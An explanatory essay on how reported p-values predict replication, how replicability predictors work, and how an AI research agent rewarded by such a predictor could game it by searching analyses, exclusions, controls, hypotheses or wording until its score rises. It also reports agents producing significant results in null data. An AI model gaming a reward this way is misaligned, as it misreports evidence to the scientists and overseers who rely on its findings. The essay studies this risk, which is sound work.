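# Reported p-values as replication cues, and how AI research agents can game them

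## What a p-value says about whether a result will replicate

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Researchers in many sciences call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05. Many significant results do not replicate. *P in the right place* describes a large project in which psychologists repeated 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97% had p-values below 0.05, but only 36% of the repeats did. Statisticians have since built models that try to predict which findings will replicate, and the reported p-value is one of the best predictors in those models.

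A direct replication repeats a study with the same method on new data, to see whether the result recurs. A computational reproduction reruns the analysis on the original data, to check the reported numbers. (Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Replication Markets* that AI researchers have often swapped the words "replication" and "reproduction".) If the original result was a fluke of the sample, a computational reproduction will return the same result, so only new data can expose the fluke. Most projects count a direct replication as successful when it finds an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, used that criterion to build a replicability predictor, a model that estimates from a paper or its features the probability that a direct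 replication would succeed.

Suppose a laboratory trains a research agent, an AI system that carries out research steps itself, including writing and running analysis code. The laboratory wants findings that replicate but can't wait for replications, so it rewards the agent with the predictor's output. That output is a surrogate reward, a quick score used in place of the slow outcome the laboratory wants. The agent analyses an economics experiment and reports p = 0.05. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that a finding in experimental economics with that p-value has a 25% chance of replicating at the original sample size. The chance is 40% at p = 0.01 and reaches 80% only below p = 0.00006. An agent that gets from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore raises its reward by more than half. The increase is fair if the agent recruited more participants.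 But the agent gets the same increase if it tried different rules for excluding participants until the p-value fell, which makes the finding no more likely to be true.

### Why an honest p-value carries information

When there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely. By definition, 5% of such studies give a p-value of 0.05 or less and 1% give 0.01 or less, and any range 0.01 wide contains 1% of the results. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (Held, 2018) uses this uniform distribution as its baseline for judging replications.

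When an effect is real, p-values from repeated studies cluster near zero. The z-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a z-value of 1.96 in either direction corresponds to p = 0.05. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, z-values from repeated studies follow a bell curve centered on 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1. Each study then has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05. The chance of a p-value at or below 0.001 is 31%, compared with 0.1% when there is no effect, so a p-value that low is about 300 times as common with this effect as without one. The difference is much smaller for p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, which occur in 2.7% of studies with this effect and 1% of studies without one. The exact p-value is therefore worth having, because a predictor that uses only whether a result is significant loses most of this information.

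How much a given p-value should move anyone also depends on how many of the effects under test are real. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which each effect is either real or absent. Let T be the share of significant findings that are true. The chance that a significant finding yields a significant replication is then

T × (power of the replication) + (1 − T) × (significance threshold).

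If half the significant findings are true and replications have 90% power, the expected share of replications that are significant at the 5% level is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 48%. The formula assumes that the original study and its replication are independent given whether the finding is true, which shared materials or participants would violate.

### From the p-value to a probability

Real effects come in all sizes, so a more useful calculation starts from the estimate itself. Assume for the moment that the true effect equals the original estimate exactly. A replication of the same size has the same standard error, so its z-value scatters around the original z with a standard deviation of 1. It succeeds if it lands at 1.96 or beyond in the same direction. The probability of that is

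Φ(z − 1.96),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. An original p-value of 0.05 means z = 1.96, and Φ(0) is 50%. For p = 0.005, z is 2.81 and the chance is 80%. For p = 0.001, z is 3.29 and the chance is 91%.

The 50% figure surprises people who think a significant result is almost certain to replicate. Piper, Grittner and colleagues (2019) illustrated it in *Exact replication* with their own data. They had given valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, to ten mice after a stroke and compared them with ten untreated mice. The treated mice had 37% less brain damage (p = 0.047). If that estimate was exactly right, repeating the experiment with another 20 mice would have had a 52% chance of producing a significant result. Instead of using more mice, the team preregistered and filmed a coin toss, with heads standing for a successful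 replication, and got heads.

The assumption behind these figures is generous, because the original estimate has sampling error too. One medical trial in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* shows how much this can matter. Taking the trial's estimate as true gives a same-size repeat a 98.1% chance of success, but across the effects inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval the chance runs from 52.6% to 100%. Averaging over that kind of uncertainty changes the formula slightly. The original and the replication each contribute a variance of 1, so the replication's z-value now scatters around the original with a standard deviation of √2, and the probability becomes

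Φ((z − 1.96)/√2).

Dividing by √2 shrinks the distance from the threshold, which moves every probability towards 50%. The chance for p = 0.005 falls from 80% to 73%, and for p = 0.001 from 91% to 83%. The chance for p = 0.1, which is on the other side of the threshold, rises slightly. At exactly p = 0.05 the chance stays at 50%, because the true effect is as likely to be above the estimate as below it.

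Even this version wrongly treats all effect sizes as equally plausible beforehand. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) replaced that assumption with data from 45,955 results in the Cochrane database of medical trials. They used the distribution of z-values to estimate the distribution of true effects, and found that the median trial had only 15% power. Vu and Faridani did something similar for the experimental literatures in their study. Both corrections lower the probabilities substantially.

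| Original p-value | z | True effect equals the estimate | Sampling error included | Cochrane trials (van Zwet and Goodman) | Economics experiments (Vu and Faridani) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 38% | 41% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% | 67% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 80% | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 91% | 83% | 64% | – |

The chance of replication also depends on the field. For experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, Vu and Faridani estimate that a result with p = 0.05 has only a 10% chance of replicating. A predictor calibrated on one literature may be badly wrong in another, even if every p-value in both was reported honestly.

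### Why significant estimates run large

The gap between the middle columns and the right-hand ones comes from a selection effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. In a trial with the median Cochrane power of 15%, the true effect is about 0.92 standard errors from zero. The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach significance, so any significant estimate overstates the size of the effect more than twofold. Even if no one has done anything wrong, estimates that are right on average across all trials are too large on average among the trials that reach significance.

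In the 131 pairs of studies that Altmejd and colleagues assembled, the replication effect was on average 0.49 times the original. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* mentions that, to allow for this shrinkage, some replication projects cut the original estimate by 25% or even 50% before working out how many participants they need.

A low probability of replication does not mean that a finding is probably false. In the Cochrane data, a result at p = 0.05 has only a 29% chance of success in a same-size repeat, but a 93% chance of pointing in the right direction. Vu and Faridani calculate the probability that an effect is close to zero, which they define as so small that a same-size replication would succeed less than 5% of the time. At p = 0.05 this probability is 16% in experimental economics but 76% in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, so treating a low probability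 of replication as a sign of a false finding is more accurate there.

Some statisticians object to turning p-values into replication probabilities. In *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, Senn (2002) responded to Steven Goodman, who had published the 50% calculation ten years earlier. Senn accepted the arithmetic but objected that scientists draw inferences about the state of nature, while a replication probability also depends on the size chosen for the next study. He also thought the modest probability was desirable, because if a low p-value nearly guaranteed another, an imagined second trial would be worth almost as much as a real one. In *Modest replication probabilities of p-values*, Mayo (2025) uses Senn's letter to argue against newer attempts at the same conversion.

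Senn seems right about inference, but someone building a predictor wants to forecast a particular event, so the conversion is legitimate for that purpose. His point about sample size still applies. Vu and Faridani find that economics results at p = 0.05 from observational data replicate with probability 0.43 to 0.50, compared with 0.34 for randomised trials, even though some of the observational methods show more signs of p-hacking (trying several analyses and reporting one because its p-value is low). The observational studies have larger samples, so a reward for predicted replication is partly a reward for using large datasets.

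### The condition behind all these figures

Every probability above assumes that the researcher chose the analysis without regard to its result. The bell curve around the true effect describes the results of a fixed analysis over repeated samples, so it doesn't apply to the best result from twenty analyses of one sample.

This condition is narrower than it may sound, because some kinds of selection do no harm. Vu and Faridani prove that publication bias does not change the link between p-value and replication probability if publication depends only on the size of the test statistic. Journals that reject null results change how many findings appear at each p-value, but not the mix of true effects among findings at p = 0.03, because they treat all of those alike. Picking the lowest p-value from many analyses of the same question does change the link, because the reported number then depends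 on how many analyses were run as well as on the effect. A p-value of 0.03 picked from twenty analyses is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a single analysis.

Vu and Faridani consider a mild breach, in which a researcher misreports a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049. The finding is still only as likely to replicate as one with a p-value of 0.06, but that probability is nearly identical to the one for 0.049, so they doubt that such nudging explains much of the low replicability of published work. This is less reassuring about agents than about journals, because a human author mostly wants to get under 0.05, while an agent rewarded for the predicted probability of replication gains little by crossing that threshold and much more by going well below it. On the Cochrane figures, going from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the prediction from 29% to 64%. If the agent got the lower p-value by searching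 for it, the actual chance of replication has not risen to match.

Vu and Faridani checked their p-value forecasts against 70 replications and found them well calibrated, with slightly smaller errors overall than prediction markets in which academics had bet on the outcomes. However, the original authors in that sample were writing for journals. They had no reward for a high forecast, and none of them was trying to raise one. Altmejd and colleagues warned that using their own model would probably change how scientists design studies and could make the model less accurate.

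### Why a surrogate is tempting anyway

The obvious remedy is to base the agent's reward on real replications, but these need large samples. Suppose the original result had p = 0.05 and the replicators want 80% power. Held calculates that they need twice the original sample if they take the original estimate at face value, and 3.7 times if they allow for its sampling error. Using the Cochrane record, van Zwet and Goodman put the figure at more than 16 times. Actual projects use sample sizes somewhere in between. The replications in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* averaged 1,018 participants, against 292 in the originals, and online experiments are among the easier ones to repeat.

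SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019, shows how few claims are retested at scale. It aimed to attach confidence scores to some 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. Liu and colleagues, whose team collected human forecasts for it, were rating over 6,000 claims from that literature. The programme planned about 100 direct replications and about 150 further tests on existing datasets, so roughly 4% of the claims would be tested on data not used in the original study. Liu and colleagues suggest that such scores could also give researchers an incentive to make their work more replicable, which is already close to using the scores as a reward. They add that even repeating the original computation is largely theoretical for the largest computing projects, such as AlphaGo.

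Training an agent requires feedback within minutes, on far more attempts than SCORE had claims. A replication takes months, and its yes-or-no result is noisy, since even with 90% power, replications miss one in ten real effects. A predictor gives a result immediately and at almost no cost, based on numbers that the agent wrote in its own paper.

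## How replicability predictors use p-values

Altmejd and colleagues reported which inputs their model relied on most, so their results help show how much of a predicted probability comes from the p-value. They began with 144 effects from four replication projects. The largest was the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which only 36% of the replications were significant. After dropping cases with missing data, they had 131 pairs of original study and replication. The replication succeeded in 56 pairs and failed in 75.

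For each pair of original and replication studies, Altmejd and colleagues collected as many features as they could that someone might know before the replication began. Some were statistical, such as the sample size, the effect size, the p-value, and whether the finding was an interaction (an effect of one variable that depends on another). Others described the paper and its authors, including its length, its citations, and how the experimenters paid their participants. Altmejd and colleagues offered no theory of why any feature should matter and used the algorithm to find which ones predicted replication.

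The best-performing algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts studies by a series of cutoffs. It might first separate small samples from large ones, then interactions from other findings within each group, and predict success or failure for each resulting group. Each tree uses a random subset of the features, so their errors differ and the average is steadier than any single tree's prediction.

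A flexible model can memorise 131 pairs, so the team tested theirs by nested cross-validation. They split the pairs into five parts and trained on four, using a further tenfold split within those four to choose the model's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They then measured accuracy on the unused fifth part, and repeated this with new splits until they had 100 results.

The median accuracy was about 70%, compared with 57% for predicting failure every time. The forest correctly classified 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. Its median AUC (area under the curve) was 0.79. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

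The team had also used these results to choose the random forest over other algorithms, so the results could overstate the model's accuracy. As a check, they registered predictions for 21 further experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before the replications took place. The model predicted 15 of the 21 outcomes correctly (71%). That is only two more than predicting success every time would have got right, since *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 of the findings as successes. A prediction market on the same studies got 18 right. A second version of the model, which forecast the size of the replication effect relative to the original, explained 19% of the variation in cross-validation but only 7% in the new studies.

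### One statistic under three names

The forest's trees used the original study's post-hoc power, p-value and effect size more often than any other features. Altmejd and colleagues describe these three as non-linear transformations of one another.

Post-hoc power is the quantity Φ(z − 1.96) from the previous section, so it depends only on the p-value and adds no information to it. Effect size is a transformation of the p-value only when the sample size is fixed. A correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.03 with 50 participants and about 0.00002 with 200. But an agent working on a given dataset has a roughly fixed sample size, so any choice of analysis that lowers the p-value also raises the effect size and the post-hoc power. This shifts the model's three most important inputs in the agent's favour. Because these inputs overlap, deleting the p-value alone would leave most of its information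 in the model.

The team also trained a version of the forest on only the original effect size and p-value. It was less accurate than the full forest but did about as well as a linear model with every feature, which had a median AUC of 0.72. By that measure, two numbers from the results section provide roughly three quarters of the full forest's improvement over guessing. Leaving out the academic discipline, or everything about the replication itself, did not reduce accuracy.

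Whether the finding was an interaction was among the most informative of the remaining features. Of the 41 interactions, 8 replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Even this feature may partly reflect statistical strength, since interactions need larger samples than main effects, and both the original studies and their replications may have been too small.

### Do predictors penalise p-values just under 0.05?

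The feature ranking counts how often the trees use a feature. It doesn't show whether a high value raises or lowers the prediction, and different trees can use the same feature in opposite directions. The ranking therefore can't confirm the common assumption that these models give lower scores to results that barely reach significance.

Replication rates at different p-values are more direct evidence. Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four forecasting studies, including 40 findings from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Many papers report only that p was below 0.05, so the team sorted the findings into two bands. About 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. Findings in the lower band replicated more often in all four projects.

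Any competent model trained on such data will score a p-value of 0.04 below one of 0.001. But the data can't show whether p-values just under 0.05 deserve an extra penalty, because the upper band mixes results at 0.006 with results at 0.049. Vu and Faridani's estimates for economics experiments suggest they don't, since the chance of replication falls gradually as the p-value rises past 0.05. A random forest's scores might still jump at certain p-values, because its trees split on cutoffs. With so few training cases, the locations of those jumps would depend on the particular sample, and an agent that could query the model repeatedly could find them.

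The two bands also provide a baseline for judging more complex methods. Based on the rates that Gordon and colleagues give, a rule that predicts success whenever p is at or below 0.005, and failure otherwise, would be right about 73% of the time on their 103 findings. Prediction markets on the same findings were also right 73% of the time, even though researchers could read the papers and the replication plans and bet real money over two weeks of trading. The market prices did contain more information than the rule, because they show degrees of confidence. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value band.

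Markets were also much better at predicting failures than successes. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) counts 28 correct predictions among the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, but only 47 among the 72 that they predicted would succeed. This makes the markets useful for choosing which papers to distrust. But a research agent is rewarded when its findings are predicted to replicate, and about a third of those predictions were wrong.

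### Predictors that read the text

A predictor can also use a paper's text. In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020), Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained a model on the text of papers with known replication results. An earlier conference abstract, Yang's *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (2019), lists 96 studies for training and 317 for testing. In the published paper, accuracy on new studies ranged from 65% to 78%, and the model predicted replication better from a paper's text than from its reported statistics.

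In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) applied a text model to more than 14,000 papers. They deleted p-values and sample sizes from the training text, but the model's scores still correlated with the papers' p-values (−0.42). They took this as evidence that the model had learned something about replicability. Apparently authors write differently about strong and weak results, or strong results come from kinds of research with their own vocabulary.

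In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt the model and found a weaker correlation with p-values, −0.23. They also found that 37 of the 388 training entries were duplicates and that three papers had conflicting labels. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy because the same paper may appear in both the training and the test data. After they removed the duplicates, accuracy was 70%, slightly above the original's 68%. But they had also tuned the model's settings, so the comparison doesn't show that the duplicates were harmless.

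Their other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that the model's scores correlated with 75 of 220 common measures of language style in a sample of 100 papers, although only five of these correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Papers that mentioned more named people, places and organisations received lower scores, with a correlation of −0.45, which is stronger than the rebuilt model's correlation with the p-value. An agent that writes its own paper controls the wording at least as fully as it controls the analysis. Replacing a statistical predictor with a text model would therefore give the agent something different to game, and probably something easier, since rewording a paragraph doesn't require another analysis. The essay *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, from AI Snake Oil, rejects this use of machine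 learning altogether.

### Results from the SCORE programme

The SCORE programme has since produced a much larger set of replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers and found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55%). The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, so chance can explain few of the failures unless the original estimates were too large.

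Human forecasters did reasonably well on these claims, according to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, evaluated three of the programme's automated systems and found that they couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't, though they matched the overall spread of expert opinion fairly well. The systems used methods ranging from simulated betting markets to analysis of a paper's arguments. Because the developers had only a limited set of replication outcomes, they designed the systems to predict what human experts would think of each claim. If an agent were rewarded with such a system's score, the reward would be two steps away from a real replication, because the score is an estimate of an expert's estimate.

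Some of the same researchers later combined a simulated market with human traders. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), trading programs buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the closing price serves as the predicted probability. Each program represents a past replication and trades when a new paper resembles that case closely enough on 41 features. An earlier pilot, *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023), lists reported p-values among the 41. All eight traders whom the team interviewed for the pilot also said they looked at p-values, so the human side of the market is not independent of the statistic either.

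For the 2026 experiment, the team trained the programs on 402 past replications and held out 30 SCORE studies, five from each of six fields. In all, 97 researchers traded alongside the programs in 12-hour sessions. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the combined markets matched or beat the programs alone in every field except marketing and education.

The published prices suggest that the programs had little ability to tell which studies would replicate. Without human traders, they priced all 30 studies between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that every one would replicate. Since 17 did, the programs were right 17 times, the same score as predicting success every time without reading the studies. Their average price was 0.67 for the studies that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed. Adding human traders reduced the average error from 0.47 to 0.45, but the combined market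 predicted only 16 results correctly. The team also ran markets without programs for 15 studies in economics, sociology and psychology. Humans alone predicted 9 of these results correctly, the programs alone 8 and the combined market 7, but differences that small could easily be luck.

### Language models as predictors

Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a public competition that is the broadest recent test of automated prediction. Teams had to give each claim a probability of replicating, and could use language models, agents built on them or older kinds of machine learning. The organisers supplied the p-value and effect size where available, along with hundreds of past replication results for training. The outcomes of the test claims were still unpublished, so no language model could have had access to them.

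The organisers judged entries by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a successful replication counted as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 on 132 claims. Claims with predictions in the top fifth replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth.

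This is a surprisingly poor result for teams that had the p-values, given how well a single cutoff sorted the 103 earlier findings. The mix of research may partly explain it. Most of the earlier findings were experiments in psychology and economics, while the SCORE claims come from many fields and include analyses of large existing datasets, where a p-value of 0.03 can mean something quite different. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* (2025) similarly notes in its introduction that the strength of the original evidence explains only a modest amount of the variation in replication success and may not carry over between fields.

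The organisers then released the first-round outcomes as training data, and the entries improved. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that all 15 teams scored below 0.25 on 130 new claims from SCORE. Claims in the top fifth of predictions now replicated 78% of the time, and those in the bottom fifth 33%. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline. The organisers want to see models score consistently below 0.20 before they treat automated prediction as a workable way to assess research. They have published the results by team, not by method, so it is unclear how much the language models contributed.

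Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested a way to predict replicability without using the reported p-value. They had four language models answer as participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%, and GPT-4o reached 67%. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

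Nine of the 14 studies had replicated. If the F1 score treats replication as the positive result, calling all 14 replicable would have scored 78%, so the best model may have done no better than that. The replication results were also already public and may have been in the models' training data. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The approach is still relevant to gaming because searching for a lower p-value in the original data would not affect the simulated participants. An agent could still game the method by looking for effects that language models tend to reproduce, whether or not people show them.

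### Whose papers the predictors were tested on

The table sets the accuracy of these predictors beside the score for giving the same answer every time.

| Predictor | Access to the p-value | Test papers | Correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Altmejd and colleagues) | Yes | 21, published 2010–2015 | 71% | 62% |
| Prediction markets (Gordon and colleagues) | Traders could read it | 103, published 1977–2015 | 73% | 51% |
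| Trading programs without humans (Chakravorti and colleagues) | Yes | 30, published 2009–2018 | 57% | 57% |
| Challenge round 1, median (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*) | Where available | 132, published 2009–2018 | 51% | 52% |
| Challenge round 2, median (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*) | Where available | 130, published 2009–2018 | 63% | 55% |

The papers in the table all appeared before Altmejd and colleagues published their model in 2019, so the people who wrote them had no replicability score to raise. The same is true of the papers in Vu and Faridani's sample, the ordinary published papers used to train and test the text models, and the 14 studies that Saynova and colleagues simulated. Competitors in the challenge worked hard to improve their predictions, but nobody was writing papers to score well. These accuracy figures therefore can't be carried over to an agent that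 receives the score as its reward.

In the third round of the challenge, the claims to which the models gave their highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests several reasons, including a lower overall replication rate than in the earlier rounds, a different source of claims and the small sample, but none that involves gaming. An agent rewarded for a high predicted probability would push its papers into this top range, where the predictions were already too high even when authors weren't trying to raise them.

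## How searching over analyses lowers a p-value and misleads a predictor

An agent can lower a p-value using real data and standard statistics, because any analysis involves many ordinary choices that affect the p-value. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this with a real experiment in *False-Positive Psychology*. They reported that 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune, and that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Every number they reported was accurate, even though a song cannot change a listener's birth date.

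Their account left a lot out. The study had 34 students, and some of them heard a third song. The students answered ten questions besides giving their birth date and their father's age. The researchers checked the result after roughly every ten participants and hadn't decided in advance when to stop. They also adjusted for the father's age, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

Analytic flexibility, the set of defensible choices open to whoever analyses a dataset, is often large. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, Simmons and colleagues found that the cutoff for discarding a response as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so a researcher can pick the one that gives the lowest p-value and still offer a plausible reason for it.

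### The choices that move a p-value

To measure how much this flexibility matters, Simmons and colleagues generated data with no effect, analysed each dataset in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. A single analysis would be significant 5% of the time. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) ran similar simulations for 12 kinds of p-hacking. The table gives both teams' results.

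| Choice | What the simulated researcher tried | False positives | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Outcome | Ten unrelated outcomes | about 40% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Subgroup | The whole sample, then each half of one two-way split | just over 10% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Exclusions | Twelve methods of finding outliers | almost 30% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
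| Controls | With and without gender, alone or as an interaction | 11.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Conditions | Any two of three experimental groups, or all three | 12.6% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Transformation | Logarithm, reciprocal or square root of a variable | over 25% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Type of test | A t-test and several standard alternatives | about 7.5% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
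| Stopping rule | One extra test after adding 10 people per group | 7.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Stopping rule | A test after each addition, from 10 to 50 people per group | 22% | Simmons and colleagues |

When Simmons and colleagues used two outcomes, one extra test, the gender control and the three groups together, 60.7% of the datasets produced a significant result. Larger samples offer little protection. In most of Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, the false-positive rate was about as high with 300 participants as with 30.

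An agent that receives a finished dataset can't decide when to stop collecting data, but it can make all the other choices. It may also be free to choose the hypothesis. A dataset with 50 variables has 1,225 pairs. If no two variables were related, about 61 pairs would still be significant at 0.05, and one would probably have a p-value near 0.001. The agent could then write an introduction that predicts that relationship. Stefan and Schönbrodt treat this practice, hypothesising after the results are known, as closely related to p-hacking.

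### How many tries it takes

If there is no effect, one analysis has a probability *a* of giving a p-value of *a* or less, and a probability of 1 − *a* of missing. The chance that *k* independent analyses all miss is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

If there is no real effect, an agent that makes *k* independent tries at threshold *a* has a 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* chance of getting at least one significant result. At a threshold of 0.05, that chance is 64% with 20 tries and 40% with ten, which matches Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulation of ten unrelated outcomes. The agent needs roughly 0.69/*a* tries for an even chance.

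| Target p-value | Chance of reaching it in 20 tries | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Chance of replication implied by the Cochrane trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 14 | 59 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 69 | 299 | 44% |
| 0.005 | 10% | 139 | 598 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 693 | 2,995 | 64% |

The last column repeats van Zwet and Goodman's estimates for results found without a search. An agent that makes 693 tries instead of 14 can aim for a lower p-value with the same even chance of reaching it, and a result that reaches it gets a much higher prediction. In both cases, the agent has learned nothing about whether the effect exists.

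These figures count effects in either direction. If the agent needs an effect in a particular direction, each try is half as likely to succeed, and it needs 28 tries for an even chance of reaching 0.05.

The same formula can adjust a reported p-value for the search that produced it. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses and reports the one with the lowest p-value, 0.03. If there were no effect, the lowest of 20 p-values would be 0.03 or less 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20), so the evidence is about as strong as a p-value of 0.46 from one planned analysis.

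### When the analyses overlap

Most searches reuse the same data, so the analyses are not independent. If two outcomes measure nearly the same thing, the second analysis mostly repeats the chance variation in the first. Simmons and colleagues ran three tests on two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and got a false-positive rate of 9.5%, compared with the 14% expected from three independent tests.

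Stefan and Schönbrodt describe two simulations by Michael Ingre in which the effect of overlap differed widely. In one, Ingre combined ten ways of coding age with eight ways of grouping people by their years of night work, and the false-positive rate rose only slightly. In the other, he varied the questionnaire scales used for two predictors across five regression models, and the rate reached 97%. The number of analyses alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a search has distorted the result.

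We can account for overlap by calculating how many independent tries would succeed as often. Simmons and colleagues' four choices produce 72 analyses if fully crossed, but their 60.7% success rate at a threshold of 0.05 is what 18 independent tries would give. At a threshold of 0.01, their search succeeded 21.5% of the time, which corresponds to 24 independent tries. Overlap gives less protection at the lower threshold because correlated analyses tend to agree more about middling results than about extreme ones. This matters when an agent is searching for a p-value far below 0.05.

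An agent can also reduce the overlap by choosing analyses that differ more. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that p-hacking works best when the datasets under test are dissimilar, so switching to a new outcome usually helps more than switching to a slightly different test. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, as the pool of candidate control variables grows, it becomes almost certain to contain one that pushes the test statistic past the threshold. Some controls can make the statistic arbitrarily large. The paper remarks that a human rarely needs such an extreme value and may look more convincing without it, but an agent rewarded for low p-values would have a reason to prefer one.

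The number of tries to count can be unclear. The false-positive rate depends on how many analyses a researcher would have been willing to run, so it is the same whether the researcher succeeds on the first of 20 possible tries or the last. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, add that people can bias a result in this way without realising they are doing anything improper. An agent might look at a graph, notice that the effect seems larger among women, and run a single test on women. Its run log, the record of every analysis it executed, would then contain only one test. Simmons and colleagues rejected correcting each p-value for the number of choices made because nobody could say which choices to count.

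### What changes when analysis is cheap

All these tricks are older than research agents, but agents can try many more analyses than a person working by hand. Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that researchers do not automate their searches, so they limited their simulations. With ten control variables, their simulated researcher tries 20 models, first with no controls, then with each control alone, and then with more and more of them together. Trying every combination would take 1,024 models. They left that out because it would require a script, but an agent can write one in seconds.

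If a person needs an hour for each analysis, it takes about two working days to have an even chance of finding p ≤ 0.05, and about four months to have an even chance of finding p ≤ 0.001. Few people would search for four months, and colleagues would probably notice if they did. An agent that needs one minute for each analysis could do the longer search in less than 12 hours, or in about an hour with 12 copies running at once.

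Fishman and Sekeres (2026) analyse this change in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. In their model, each test has a cost, and researchers decide when to stop testing and what to disclose. They conclude that "every evidence norm is secretly a cost norm". A significant result used to count as evidence partly because searching for one took effort, and that reason disappears as the cost falls. Shin (2026) similarly warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that coding agents make it fast and cheap to search over model specifications while widening the range of hidden choices behind a result.

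Asking for more checks on each result may not make it as strong as evidence again. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* argues that a fixed list of robustness checks, extra analyses meant to show that a result doesn't depend on one choice, also provides less evidence when tests are easy to run. An agent can keep searching until it finds a result that passes the checks too. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* gives an example in which the researcher also makes the standard tests of a model's specification come out favourably.

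Agents can already produce significant results in data with no effects. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents such data and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

### How a search misleads the predictor

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true, and run one analysis of each with 80% power. They get significant results for 240 of the true hypotheses and for 35 of the 700 false ones. About 87% of the significant results are therefore true.

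Now suppose an agent makes up to 14 independent tries at each hypothesis. For a false hypothesis, the chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% to 51%, so about 359 of the false ones reach significance. If all 300 true ones do as well, only 46% of the significant results are true. The agent then has 60 more true positives than the researchers did, and about 324 more false positives.

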